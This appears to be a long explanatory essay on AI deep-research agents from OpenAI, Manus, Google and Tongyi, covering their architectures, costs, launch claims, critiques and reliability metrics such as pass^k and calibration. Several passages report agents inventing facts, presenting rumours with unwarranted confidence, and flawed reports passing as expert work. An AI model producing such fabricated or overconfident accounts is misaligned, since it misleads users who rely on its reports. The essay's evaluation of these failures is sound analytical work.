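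Manus later added parallel agents too. Manus' *Wide Research*, a post from October 2025, says that when a single agent researches a list of similar items, it does good work on the first five, gets worse from the sixth to the eighth, and starts inventing material at about the ninth. Wide Research gives each item to a separate copy of Manus with a new virtual computer and an empty context. In a demonstration, Ji used it to compare 100 sneakers, with one agent for each shoe. The copies don't communicate, so one copy's inventions can't spread to another. A main controller then combines the results.

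Manus says that with this method the fiftieth item gets the same treatment as the first. It offers no test results for that claim or for the point at which it says fabrication begins, and it was promoting the feature as the solution. The reasoning is plausible for a list of bus models, since each needs the same set of facts. But all the copies depend on the controller's instructions. If the controller requests "range" without specifying the temperature, it may receive forty figures that it can't compare. Manus advises against using Wide Research when each step depends heavily on the last, as it would if the official's agent read about a disappointing winter trial and went on to investigate heaters and then chargers.

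### The limits of the context window

The context window constrains all three designs. Tongyi's agent had a 128,000-token window in its tests. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside the context because it would otherwise lose the plan when a run exceeds 200,000 tokens. A larger window solves only part of the problem. Ji observes that models tend to perform worse beyond a certain length even when the text fits.

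A long context also costs more money, because the model processes all of it again before each tool call, and Manus needs about 50 calls for a typical task. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, the context reaches 100,000 tokens after 50 calls, but the model has processed about 2.5 million in total. On average, Manus processes around 100 input tokens for each output token. Software can store the calculations for text that hasn't changed, and Ji gives a Claude Sonnet price of $0.30 per million tokens for this text, against $3 for new text. In this example, storage would cut the cost of input from about $7.65 to about $1. A change near the beginning of the context means the calculations for everything after it must be redone, so Manus avoids putting even the current time there.

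Tongyi's agent can manage its context by rewriting a summary as it works. At each step t the model receives the question, its previous summary S_{t−1}, its latest action a_t and the result o_t, and produces a new summary along with its next thought and action:

S_t, τ_{t+1}, a_{t+1} ~ π(· | S_{t−1}, a_t, o_t)

The context stays short however long the search lasts, but the model loses access to anything the summary omits. In the invented run, that would include the heater.

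Ji argues that any irreversible compression is risky, because no one can predict which detail will matter ten steps later. Manus therefore removes a page's text from the context but keeps its address, so the agent can reopen the page. Manus also stores longer notes in files. This would keep the operator's table available, but the agent would still need a reason to return to it.

Manus' agent also keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as the task progresses. This puts the goals back at the end of the context, where they are more likely to affect what the model does. If the list included "no diesel equipment", the condition would reappear throughout the run and might prompt the agent to check the heater. But repetition can also do harm. Ji found that when Manus reviewed 20 résumés in a row, it tended to repeat similar actions even when they no longer suited the case. The remedy was to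 vary the format and wording of the context slightly.

### What more searching buys

OpenAI reported that its system passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls. Anthropic found a similar relationship on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. BrowseComp may exaggerate the benefit, since every question has an answer somewhere and another search might find it.

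Google sells the extra effort as a separate product. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, describe an agent that spends more computation on reasoning, searching and refining its report. Google's estimates for a single task are:

| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | about 80 | up to about 160 |
| Input tokens | about 250,000 | up to about 900,000 |
| Output tokens | about 60,000 | up to about 80,000 |
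| Cost | $1–3 | $3–7 |

Max can do twice as many searches and read more than three times as much text, but it produces only about a third more output, so most of the additional money pays for reading. Haas and Tadepalli report that Max consults significantly more sources than Google's agent of December 2025 and notices details that the older agent often missed. Google had also changed the underlying model, so the additional searches alone may not explain the improvement.

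Another way to use more computation is to repeat the whole run. OpenAI raised its score on GAIA from 67.4% to 72.6% by combining 64 attempts at each question into a consensus answer. This works for short answers because software can count how often each one occurs, but long reports need another method. In the Tongyi team's Heavy Mode, several agents research the same question independently, and another model combines their answers. It reads only their final summaries, since the full records of even two or three runs might not fit in its context.

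Independent runs could have helped the official. If a second agent had recorded 170 km instead of 240 km, the disagreement might have prompted someone to recheck the table. A longer single run is less certain to help, because once the agent has marked winter range as finished, it may spend the next 80 searches on grants and chargers.

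## What did OpenAI and Manus promise, and on what evidence?

When OpenAI announced deep research on 2 February 2025, it promised "a comprehensive report at the level of a research analyst" and said the system would do in tens of minutes what takes a person many hours. OpenAI built the product for people in finance, science, policy and engineering, but also recommended it to shoppers comparing cars, appliances or furniture.

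The case for such a product depends on how long its reports take to check. The official might need two days to find a dozen winter bus trials but only an hour to follow a dozen citations. OpenAI promised that every report would come with clear citations and a summary of the system's thinking, so that users could easily verify it. If that were true, a report with a few mistakes would still be worth having, because the user could correct them in far less time than the research would have taken.

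### OpenAI's test results

Humanity's Last Exam had more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, from linguistics to rocket science. The model behind deep research answered 26.6% of them correctly, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, and 3.3% for GPT-4o. The second-highest score in OpenAI's table was 13.0%, from its o3-mini model, which was tested only on the questions that didn't need images. Deep research was the only entry that OpenAI listed as having a browser and Python, so its lead could come from a better model, better tools or both. The distinction hardly matters to customers, who get both the model and the tools, but few of them ask questions like those in the exam.

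GAIA is closer to the work OpenAI was selling. It tests general AI assistants at three levels of difficulty, with questions that call for reasoning and for tools such as web browsing. In one example OpenAI published, the agent has to find the one conference paper published by the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that doesn't mention plasmons, and name the nano-compound it studies. In the published log, the agent searched the journal's site, had trouble opening pages, considered looking for stored copies, and narrowed the search to four papers. OpenAI hid the answer to protect the benchmark.

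With one try per question, deep research averaged 67.36% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with a previous record of 63.64%. OpenAI blocked several websites during the test because the answers had leaked online. Taking the consensus of 64 tries raised the score to 72.57%, but customers get only one try per request.

OpenAI also ran an internal test on expert-level tasks and reported that experts judged deep research to have automated hours of difficult manual investigation. In one example, a researcher asked how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases, which equations predict this, and where those predictions fail. OpenAI estimated that the answer saved four hours.

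The system failed at least three quarters of the tasks in every group on this test, since the charts' vertical axes end at 20% or 25%. OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated economic value and by the hours they would take a person, and found that success was more closely related to value than to time. In One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania read the charts as showing success on 15% of high-value tasks and 9% of very high-value ones. Mollick advised scepticism about the figures because OpenAI hadn't explained its method, but thought they were "not entirely off base".

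OpenAI's explanation was that the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. The official might spend all day copying the prices of forty bus models into a table, which requires little judgement, but only half an hour deciding whether a warranty covers batteries damaged by cold, which might matter more to the council. The time a job would take a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the system can do it.

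Deep research could be good value even at a low success rate. At launch, it was available only to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, and they could make up to 100 requests a month. At a 15% success rate, a subscriber who used all 100 would get fifteen successes at about $13 each, and some of them might save an expert half a day. But the user would have to identify those fifteen, which is easy only if the failures are obvious.

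OpenAI said it had built Deep Research for people who need "thorough, precise, and reliable research". In the same announcement, it acknowledged that the system could invent facts and draw wrong inferences. It said this happened less often than with existing ChatGPT models, citing internal evaluations but giving no figures. It also said the system could mistake rumours for authoritative information and was poorly calibrated, meaning that the certainty it expressed didn't match how often it was right. If a report presents a rumour as confidently as an audited figure, the reader has no reason to check one before the other. OpenAI expected all these problems to improve quickly.

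### Manus' launch

Manus opened to invited users on 6 March 2025 with a broader promise. Manus (2025) described its product as an agent that "doesn't just think, it delivers results" while the user rests. The launch page had a gallery of finished jobs that visitors could replay step by step. In one, the agent planned a trip to Japan and made a handbook for it. In others, it compared insurance policies and recommended one, analysed an online shop's sales, and listed the business-to-business companies in a start-up programme.

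Manus's launch video showed the agent screening résumés, researching property and analysing shares. It drew more than a million views in twenty hours. Ji called the product "truly autonomous". Fortune (2025) reported a scramble for the limited invitations. China Daily reported that resellers were asking 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $13,800) for an invitation code, while The Wall Street Journal put resale prices at more than $1,000. The buyers hadn't used Manus yet, so these prices are evidence of successful publicity rather than of the agent's performance.

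Manus also claimed a record at all three levels of GAIA. The table below combines OpenAI's results with Manus' scores from eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* and, for level 3, Cross's *Autonomous Agents Firm Manus AI Regains Independence* (2026).

| GAIA score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 67.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI, one try | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% |
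| OpenAI, consensus of 64 | 78.7% | 73.2% | 58.0% |
| Manus | 86.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% |

Manus said that it had tested the same configuration that customers would use, which makes the scores more relevant to them. It took OpenAI's results from OpenAI's announcement. Manus' claim to have beaten OpenAI at every level is true of OpenAI's single-try scores, although the lead at level 2 is only one percentage point. OpenAI's consensus scores are higher than Manus' at levels 2 and 3. Cross notes that Manus' figures didn't come from independent testing.

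Early users had mixed experiences. MIT Technology Review tried Manus shortly after the launch and reported system crashes and overloaded servers, but found the agent highly intuitive and promising (the review also appeared in Globeistan as *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus*). A start-up founder quoted in All About Industries' *Cannibalizing AI competitors?* waited 50 minutes before Manus failed at step 18 of 20. A company spokesperson replied that Manus had a small team and that the closed test was mainly meant to strain the system and find its faults.

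That is a reasonable answer to complaints about overloaded servers, which are poor evidence of how well an agent does research. It is a weaker defence of the promise that users could leave the work to Manus, because a job left running overnight may complete seventeen steps and still produce no result.

### What a demonstration can show

A demonstration can prove that a system can do something, because one success is enough. It can also show people a use they hadn't considered. But it can't establish how often the system succeeds, especially when the maker chooses which run to publish.

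If an agent gets a task right one time in five, a company that records ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one success. A video of that success would look the same as a video of an agent that never fails. This matters even if neither OpenAI nor Manus meant to mislead anyone, because people preparing a launch naturally choose examples that came out well.

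Research is also hard to judge from a demo. Viewers of Manus' analysis of Tesla shares could see that it had produced an attractive dashboard, but not whether the numbers were right. The step-by-step replays are more useful than an edited video because viewers can trace a number to the page it came from, though few are likely to do so.

An error in a published example, however, suggests that ordinary reports contain errors too, because the maker had every reason to pick a good example.

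### Evans and the Japanese smartphones

In *The Deep Research problem*, published in February 2025, the analyst Benedict Evans reported such a mistake. OpenAI's announcement included a sample request for data on iPhone and Android adoption in twenty countries and for advice on where to launch an iPhone translation app. Evans, who knew the smartphone market well, checked the entry for Japan. Deep research gave 69% iPhone and 31% Android, citing the data websites Statcounter and Statista.

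Evans checked those sources. Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for at least a year. It also measures web traffic, which overstates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners tend to use their phones more. Statista had republished figures from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which were almost the reverse of OpenAI's, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. Evans doubted these too, because Kantar's numbers moved by as much as 20 percentage points from month to month. A survey by a Japanese regulator found 53% Android and 47% iPhone, so a developer relying on OpenAI's table would have wrongly believed that the iPhone dominated the market.

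OpenAI had also published GPT-4o's answer to the same request for comparison. It began by warning that the task was "challenging due to data limitations". Deep research's answer began with a table, and OpenAI praised its level of detail.

Evans thought the request was part of the problem, because "adoption" might mean sales, phones in use, share of use or spending on apps. Language models are fairly good at guessing what a person means, but the user then needs an exact number, and Evans considered exact retrieval a weakness of these models. The user would have to check every entry in the resulting table, so Evans concluded that it would save no time. Raising accuracy from 85% to 91% wouldn't help, because the user still wouldn't know which entries were wrong.

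This undermines the bargain OpenAI offered, but Evans takes the argument too far. Fewer errors do help when a mistake does little harm or is easy to notice, and Evans accepts that such uses exist. An expert who needed a 20-page report on a familiar subject could correct the system's draft in a couple of hours instead of spending a couple of days writing one. The objection is strongest for a reader like the official, who can't tell which number looks odd. Evans also checked only one entry closely, so we don't know what share of the table was wrong.

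### Other early verdicts

Mollick's experience was much better. He asked deep research when start-ups should stop exploring and begin to grow, and in about five minutes it wrote 13 pages with six citations. Many of the links led straight to the relevant passage. Mollick couldn't guarantee that everything was correct, but he saw no errors and would have been satisfied if a beginning PhD student had written the draft. This is compatible with what Evans found, since Mollick wanted an argument built from academic papers, some of which the system could read in full, while Evans checked a precise figure whose original source was hard to reach.

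Other academics disagreed about how good the system was. In The Economist's *The danger of relying on OpenAI’s Deep Research* (2025), Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto was sure that people could get papers "written" in a day into second-tier journals. Adam Kucharski, in *The shallowness of Deep Research*, expected the system's research proposals to be slightly better than GPT-4's but still not good enough to get an applicant shortlisted. These were informed impressions rather than measurements. They also concerned different kinds of work, since a good proposal needs an original idea and a competent review of existing papers doesn't.

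Willison (2025) had some great results with deep research but raised a problem that Evans hadn't stressed. Users can catch most invented claims by following the references, but this won't show them a crucial fact that the searches never found. In the official's case, every citation might be sound, but a trial that would have changed the recommendation might be missing. Willison also warned that headings, citations and confident arguments can make the system seem more expert than it is. By early May 2025, Willison nevertheless judged that research with AI-assisted search "actually works now".

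Another early critic, the business information systems lecturer Raffaele Ciriello, argued in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI’s new ‘deep research’ agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) that deep research lacks context, misses recent legal rulings and scientific updates, invents facts and can't distinguish good sources from bad ones. Ciriello ran no tests and relied on accounts from early users and journalists. Much of the criticism repeats what OpenAI had already admitted, sometimes in stronger terms. For example, OpenAI said that the system "may struggle" to recognise authoritative information, whereas Ciriello wrote that it doesn't do so at all. Mollick's report is a counterexample to Ciriello's stronger claim, because it cited only sources that Mollick considered high-quality.

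The article is more useful for its quotes from two users. Theo Sanderson was often impressed but couldn't tell whether the system had really built the computational model it described. William Gunn found the system much better than GPT-4o but complained that it gave answers instead of discussing the evidence. Both complaints concern how a reader could check the work, and more citations alone wouldn't fully resolve either.

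### Both products since launch

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper version of deep research based on the small model o4-mini, and switched users to it automatically when they had used up their allowance of the full version. OpenAI said that quality remained high but included no test scores for this version in its announcement. When it added deep research to ChatGPT agent in July, it kept the original as a separate option.

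The February 2026 update, the latest listed on OpenAI's announcement page, replaced the original o3-based model with one based on GPT-5.2. It also let users connect apps and private data sources, and restrict searches to trusted sites. Restricting searches could reduce the problem with rumours, but users have to know which sources are good. The launch scores of 26.6% and 67.36% come from the o3-based version, so they no longer describe what subscribers get.

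Manus grew quickly, but a failed takeover by Meta disrupted much of its 2026. In December 2025, Manus announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million and a total revenue run rate of $125 million. Later that month, Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for $2 billion to $3 billion, and Fortune (2025) quoted Meta as saying there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests". On 27 April 2026, China ordered the companies to undo the deal, on national-security grounds according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). On 11 August, Manus said that it would become independent again and delete some user data as part of the separation (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September under its founding team. In October, it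 raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion from investors led by Boyu Capital and including China's Tencent (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026).

The revenue is good evidence that people find Manus worth paying for, but it doesn't show how often they have to redo its work. Manus released version 2.0, with a new harness, a few days before it announced the October funding. Deutscher reports that the company promises 23.2% lower token use on some tasks and more than 28% faster processing. Neither figure measures accuracy. The new version can also give an agent an email account and a digital wallet, so a mistake could now cost the user money directly.

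At the end of August 2026, Cross still described "server busy" messages, frozen tasks and unpredictable bills, but did not count them. Cross also quoted the GAIA scores from March 2025 as if they applied to the current product, although Manus often changes its harness and can switch models.

### How Google argued its case

Google launched Deep Research Max in April 2026, mainly for developers and businesses. Haas and Tadepalli suggested running it overnight so that analysts would have due-diligence reports by morning. They promised "rigorous factuality and expert-grade analysis" and said Google was working with customers in finance and the life sciences, where there is "little margin for error".

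Their evidence consisted mainly of two charts. One compares scores on public benchmarks for retrieval and reasoning, much as OpenAI and Manus had done. The other gives the new agent's win rates against Google's December 2025 version in an internal expert evaluation. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer one system's work to another's. Because graders can compare whole reports, this evaluation is closer to what customers buy than a test with short answers. But a win rate measures improvement rather than accuracy. If the old reports had five serious errors each and the new ones had four, the new agent might win most comparisons even though every report still contained four serious errors. OpenAI's charts of expert tasks lacked detail, but they did show how often the system passed.

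Haas and Tadepalli also listed no limitations in their announcement, whereas OpenAI listed its product's limitations at launch. Google gives warnings in its developer guide, including one about prompt injection, but a manager who reads only Google's announcement won't see them.

Google put more emphasis on better sources. It was working with the financial data companies FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook so that customers could connect the agent to data they already paid for. For a financial analyst, this could reduce the reliance on second-hand web data that Evans criticised in OpenAI's sample, but the agent could still copy the wrong number from a database.

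## How does being reliable differ from being capable?

The launch videos, benchmark records and sample reports mostly showed capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability depends on how often the system succeeds, how badly it fails, and whether the user can tell that it has failed. An official who commissions one report on electric buses gets one run of the system, so it doesn't help them if another run would have gone better.

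Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. An agent can reach the right answer by an unacceptable route, so it isn't always clear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, so there are no fixed conditions to test under. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour separately, using categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

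### The parts of reliability

A research report's accuracy is the share of its claims that are right, and its completeness is how much it covers of what the user needed. A system can make a report more accurate but less complete by leaving out whatever was hard to establish.

Consistency means getting the same result when the system runs again on the same request. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record p_t, the share of runs on task t that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

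(2p_t − 1)²

A task that a system always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. A system that fails every task therefore also scores 1, so the measure means little without accuracy. But when two systems are equally accurate, consistency matters in practice, because developers can study a fixed set of failures and users can learn to avoid them, whereas failures that change from run to run are hard to plan for.

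Robustness means performing just as well when a task changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. The official would expect the same recommendation from "Should we replace our diesel buses with electric ones?" and "Is it worth switching our diesel buses to electric?" The robustness score is the system's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Agents also need to cope with web pages that fail to load and tools that return errors.

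To know which claims in a report to check, a reader needs a system with good discrimination, meaning it tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Good calibration, where stated confidence matches how often the system is right, doesn't guarantee this. A system that gives every claim 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the claims are right, but the reader still can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. Evans's complaint about OpenAI's smartphone table, that a user wouldn't know which entries were wrong, was about discrimination.

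Severity matters because two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes documents for good. Their safety score starts from a standard formula for risk:

risk = P(violation) × average severity of a violation

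Risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the violation's severity, which ranges from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the worst. An agent that breaks a rule in a minor way on 8% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.02, as one that does something disastrous on 2% of them. Few people would consider the two equally bad. Partly because an average can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

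### Scoring repeated attempts

Let p_t now be the probability that a system solves task t on one run, and assume that runs are independent. Averaging over all the tasks gives three common scores:

pass@1 = mean(p_t)

pass@k = mean(1 − (1 − p_t)^k)

pass^k = mean(p_t^k)

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A consensus score marks only the most common of k answers:

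cons@k = mean(P(the most common of k answers is right))

Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one attempt that works. The official has no such test and couldn't recognise the good report among five. Consensus needs no answer key at the time of use, but it works only for short answers.

Take two systems that each average 80%. System A solves every task with probability 0.8. System B always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.6. Over five runs,

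A: pass^5 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

B: pass^5 = ½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54%

The table adds a system C, which solves 80% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. In the table, a consensus is right when at least three of the five answers are right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 80% |
| Consensus of 5 | 94% | 84% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 54% | 80% |
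| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1 |

A scores better on pass@5 and C scores better on pass^5, so the choice depends on how the buyer will use the agent. If the official can run each task five times, A's mistakes will usually show up as disagreements between the runs. C's mistakes won't, because it fails on the same tasks every time. But if C fails only on some recognisable kind of task, such as reading scanned tables, the official can do those tasks by hand and trust C's answers on the rest.

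Pass@1, the average success rate on a single try, doesn't determine pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five tries. A pass@1 of 80% is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%. Likewise, the 67.36% that OpenAI reported on GAIA for a single try could mean a pass^5 anywhere from 14% to 67%. The consensus answer from 64 attempts was still wrong on about 27% of the questions, so many of the failures would have persisted if the questions were asked again.

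In practice, evaluators don't know p_t and have to estimate it from n runs, of which c succeed. The usual estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failures, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 4/5 would give 64%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

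### Errors in a long report

Pass^k treats each run as simply right or wrong. A long report is usually a mixture, and its length works against it. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole report is right is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

A system that gets 98% of its claims right will still put a mistake in most of its reports if each report makes 100 claims and the errors are independent. The average report would have two errors, and about a third of reports would have three or more. For 90% of reports to be free of error, the error rate would have to fall to about one claim in a thousand.

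Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because many claims in a report rest on the same page or on an earlier claim. Suppose instead that the report draws ten claims from each of ten sources, and that the agent has a 2% chance of misreading a source so badly that all ten claims from it are wrong. The error rate per claim is still 2%, but now about 82% of reports (0.98¹⁰) contain no errors. The other reports are much worse, with at least ten errors each.

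Clustering therefore makes an error-free report more likely than the simple calculation implies, but it also means that more of the report is affected when something goes wrong. In the invented bus report, one incomplete note about heaters spoiled the winter range, the charging plan, the cost estimate and the recommendation. Clustered errors can be easier to find, though. Checking one claim from each of the ten sources would reveal a source that the agent had misread throughout. If the report instead had two unrelated errors among 100 claims, a random check of ten would find at least one error only 19% of the time.

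### What repeated testing has found

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agents handled returns, exchanges and flight changes for an imaginary shop and airline, and a second language model played the customer. Each task had only one acceptable outcome under the company's rules, so software could grade the agent by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct one and checking that the agent had told the customer what they needed to know. The simulated customer's wording varied between trials, so the test measured robustness as well as consistency.

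GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try but only about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time, much as system B does, and been erratic on others.

Some variation remains even when developers try to remove it. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable one. But tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change which token ranks as most probable, and everything after it may then differ. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of programming agents, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero, under conditions that should have made them identical. The result changed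 between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

In web research, search results also vary. Shao and colleagues sent the same queries to a search engine twice in quick succession and got noticeably different results, and the results differed more after a week. The official's agent could therefore behave identically on Monday and Friday and still read different pages.

Rabanser and colleagues have done the broadest study of agents' reliability so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each, made tools fail at random, and altered details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

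Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, the benchmark closer to deep research. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, part of the same project, lists 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The consistency scores combine measures of the agent's outcomes, steps and use of resources.

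Most agents recovered well from broken tools. Rewording the questions caused more errors, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with a few fixed tools has few ways to go wrong, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to an entirely different search.

Newer models were clearly better at estimating their overall success rate (calibration), but on GAIA they had not improved at predicting which tasks they would get wrong (discrimination), and some of the latest models had become worse at it. This may be the study's most discouraging result for readers of research reports, who need to find the individual errors.

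The study is limited because it used one harness per benchmark and tested none of the commercial deep-research products. Faulty tests can make an agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked less accurate and more overconfident, because some correct solutions were marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

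*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested models without the web or tools. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Given several attempts, all five could solve every family, so the drop came from uneven use of an ability they already had.

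Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong during development, so those percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a research agent relies on visual perception mainly when reading a chart or a scanned table. But the exam shows that very strong models still have a gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently, even on tasks that take a single step, and a research run may take a hundred steps.

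### Does capability bring reliability with it?

One can reasonably argue that making systems more capable will also make them reliable. A system that is always right is also consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty. Smaller improvements help too. If system A's success rate rose from 80% to 99%, its pass^5 would rise from 33% to 95%. Recent models are also better at following rules and estimating their own success rates, perhaps because developers trained them to be.

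Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for perfect systems but note that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Khanal (2026) tested ten models on long tasks and likewise concludes in *Beyond pass@1* that evaluators should measure reliability alongside capability.

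It is uncertain how fast the gap might close. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that agents would reach full reliability in three years if progress continued at a constant rate. They doubted this would happen because they expected going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also thought that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. These are judgements, not measurements, but the final version of the study, which covered six more months of releases, still found almost no improvement on GAIA.

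A different objection is that people who review an agent's work don't need such reliability. Programmers widely adopted AI assistants that still made many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures might be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. For some purposes they don't want consistency, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one.

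This defence works only if the reviewer can catch the errors, which in research depends on how they use the draft. If an official uses the draft to find a dozen winter trials and then reads them, a bad link wastes only a few minutes. But if the official copies the draft's recommendation into a council paper, they are relying on the system almost as completely as if it had ordered the buses itself.

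## How well do they do on tasks with a checkable result?

Companies announcing research agents usually quote results from four tests that software can grade without a human, and scores on all four have risen steeply.

### Four tests with answer keys

The GAIA benchmark has 466 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or using other tools. OpenAI's example about the one conference paper that doesn't mention plasmons is one of them. The answers are names, numbers or short lists, so a program can mark them.

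OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, is known for humour, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. A single search is unlikely to find the answer, Plastic Man, but anyone who has the name can check the clues in minutes.

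Google's DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks in 17 fields and scores answers for completeness. A question in its style might ask for every Norwegian town that ran more than twenty electric buses at the end of 2023. If there are ten such towns and the agent finds eight, it loses credit for the two it missed. A standard way to score a list combines precision P, the share of listed items that are right, with recall R, the share of right items that are on the list:

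F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are ten towns to find and an agent lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, its precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is its score. This measure comes closer to the official's needs than BrowseComp does, because a reader can't tell from a list what is missing.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. If a question isn't multiple choice, a language model compares the agent's answer with the answer key. Agents may search and run code. Many of the questions would be hard even with the right page open, so a high score is weaker evidence of search skill than a high score on BrowseComp.

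### Scores at the end of 2026

| Test | Earlier score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 67.4% (OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025) | 92.4% (OPS-Agentic-Search and openJiuwen-deepagent) |
| BrowseComp | 51.5% (OpenAI's Deep Research, April 2025) | 92.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra) |
| DeepSearchQA | 66.1% (Google's agent, December 2025) | 93.3% (Google's agent, April 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 26.6% (OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2025) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

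The recent GAIA and BrowseComp figures come from Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. Steel.dev sells cloud browsers to agent developers, and its leaderboards collect scores others have published. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a new model in September 2026 and compared it with its rivals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a successor to Fable 5.1 has since been released.

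Google's agent scored 66.1% on DeepSearchQA in December 2025 and 93.3% four months later. Google made both the agent and the test, and some of the gain may come from a change in the agent's model.

The best models' BrowseComp scores are now too close together to rank them reliably. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. With 1,266 questions, a score of about 91% has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 percentage points either way. Humanity's Last Exam still separates models, but ranks them differently. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% on it and Astra 57.2%, although Fable's BrowseComp score of 87.4% was lower than Astra's.

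For each model, OpenAI reports the highest score reached at any effort setting, so a customer who chooses a faster setting could get worse results than those in the table. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its developer service, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

### When the agent finds the answer key

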